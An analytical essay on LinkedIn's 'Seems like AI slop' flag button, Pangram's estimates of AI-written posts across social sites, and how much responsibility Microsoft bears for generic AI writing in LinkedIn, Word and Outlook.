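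LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, added a "Seems like AI slop" option to a menu seven months after Nadella asked people to get beyond arguments about slop. A member who flags a post this way no longer sees it, according to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026). Engadget reports that LinkedIn also recommends the post less widely and privately tells its author that readers found it inauthentic or too reliant on AI. 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* calls the wording surprising because LinkedIn could have chosen something more neutral.

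Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks. That is under 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered members, though many of those presumably never log in. The count is also an unreliable measure of slop, because some people were probably just curious about a new button. Others may have flagged human writing by mistake, since most people recognise AI writing poorly, and honest authors lose some readers when that happens.

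Srinivasan also reported that views of posts LinkedIn classified as AI slop had fallen by 40% within a few weeks. This is encouraging, but LinkedIn decides both which posts count as slop and how often to show them. If its software misses a generic post, that post's views aren't included in the figure. The figure also measures views, not the number of posts written, so members may have been writing as much slop as ever.

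### Whether LinkedIn's button caused the slop

The best-known estimate of AI writing on LinkedIn comes from Pangram, which sells AI-detection software. Pangram found that AI had written 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. By the company's own account, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, a third of the items scanned and 62% of those flagged as AI came from LinkedIn.

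Pangram collected the data through a Chrome extension that checks posts as people scroll past them. It launched the extension on 24 April 2026 and published the results on 9 July, as PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports. The company analysed about a million posts, all from users who had agreed to share their results. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* gives the share that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated on each site:

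| Site | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when people think AI writing is everywhere, but false alarms probably explain little of the 41%. The company estimates that its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, and the detector did very well in tests by Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram.

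A bigger worry is that people who install an AI detector may not be typical readers. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the true figures are probably higher, because these people tend to block accounts that post AI text. He may be right, but people might also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text, in which case the figures would overstate how much of it everyone else sees.

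Pangram's count is also easy to misread, because its software estimates whether AI wrote a post, not whether the post is useful. The blog post *As social networks fill up with AI slop* announces that long LinkedIn posts "are 41% slop", although it later advises caution. If an engineer dictates detailed notes about a failed repair and has AI write them up, Pangram may count the post as AI-generated, but other engineers might still learn a lot from it.

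The table allows a rough guess at how much LinkedIn's own tool mattered. If LinkedIn without the tool would have had the same share of AI writing as Medium, the next highest site, then the tool accounts for 10 of the 41 percentage points among long posts, or about a quarter, and 2 of the 30 among short ones. This comparison is crude because people go to LinkedIn to impress employers and customers, so they may be keener to have AI polish their posts even without a built-in tool. In that case, a quarter would be an overestimate.

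LinkedIn must know how many posts its tool helped to write, and publishing that number would do much to settle the question. Outsiders could also compare posts from before and after the tool disappeared. They would need to check everything a sample of members posted, because LinkedIn now hides more AI writing from its feed, so a count of AI posts in the feed would fall even if nobody had changed how they write.

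Still, the critics' case is strongest here. LinkedIn could have offered proofreading from the start, as it does now, without losing much that members needed. TechCentral.ie says that LinkedIn's spending on AI helped its subscriptions and advertising grow while its writing tools led to a wave of poor content. Roslansky ran the company for most of that time. LinkedIn limited generic posts and withdrew the tool after he handed over to Daniel Shapero, though work on those changes may well have begun earlier.

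Other companies have also had to deal with AI content they once let in. Rogelberg reports that Spotify removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in a year and Substack added Pangram's detector to its site. Meta, by contrast, is building more tools for generating images and video. LinkedIn acted sooner than some companies, and a month before Roslansky's post, so Corden was wrong if he meant that Microsoft had taken no responsibility at all. Corden mentions the new button, but only as a sign that Microsoft's own people are fed up with AI.

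### Why the same remedy wouldn't work in Outlook

Microsoft has removed an AI writing tool from LinkedIn but continues to add such tools to Outlook. One reason may be that slop threatens Microsoft's revenue more directly on LinkedIn than in Outlook. LinkedIn sells advertising and subscriptions, so it loses money when a dull feed drives members away. When employees send each other dull emails, their employer loses the time, and Microsoft still collects the licence fee unless the employer notices the lost time and cancels.

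There is also a better reason for Outlook not to bury messages just because they look generic. Missing a LinkedIn post usually does no harm, but an employee who misses a badly written email from a customer might lose a contract.

A private "seems like AI slop" button would also be awkward. On LinkedIn, an author with thousands of readers won't know who pressed it, but in a team of five the sender could probably guess. Few people would press it on a message from their boss. Telling the sender what was missing from the document would be kinder and more useful.

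LinkedIn's decision to offer proofreading instead of rewriting would be easier to copy. Word and Outlook could correct a person's sentences by default and write new ones only on request. That would help people who have an opinion but struggle with grammar, without helping those who want five pages and have no opinion to express. But people at work have good reasons to want a full draft of some documents, such as a routine contract letter, and most employers would object if Microsoft removed that option.

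### The pressure on Microsoft's staff

The claim about Microsoft as an employer is the hardest to connect to Roslansky's document. Microsoft could have told managers to ignore AI use in reviews and judge only the work, as the open letter recommends. But that would have helped Roslansky only if the person who sent him the document was a Microsoft employee trying to look like a keen AI user, and nobody has established that.

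In one respect, Microsoft is more clearly responsible for its managers' influence on employees than for its tools, because an employee can ignore a button in Word much more easily than a manager's opinion. If people at Microsoft do generate reports to please their managers, their choice to send them would not excuse the company.

### The sender and the executive

Whoever sent Roslansky the document could have read it first, cut it to a paragraph, or written two sentences of their own. Nothing in Word or LinkedIn prevented that, and most of the blame for this one document belongs to the sender. They may just have been inexperienced. Someone new to these tools can easily mistake a fluent draft for a finished one, and may not realise that the reader could have produced the same thing. A short lesson from their employer or Microsoft would fix that.

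Even if the sender is to blame for a bad document, Microsoft is still responsible for what its software suggests to everyone who opens it. If a better prompt box improved one document in a hundred, no single sender would notice, but it would save readers a great deal of time over a year.

Roslansky objected to one way of using AI, not to AI itself, so selling it doesn't make him a hypocrite. He also wasn't in charge of Copilot's design, and Microsoft launched Word's automatic summary ten months before he took over Office.

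When he wrote the post, though, he had been responsible for Word and Outlook for over a year. He wrote "Let's not do that" as if he were an ordinary office worker. He could also have said what his teams would change, as Srinivasan had done for LinkedIn a month earlier.
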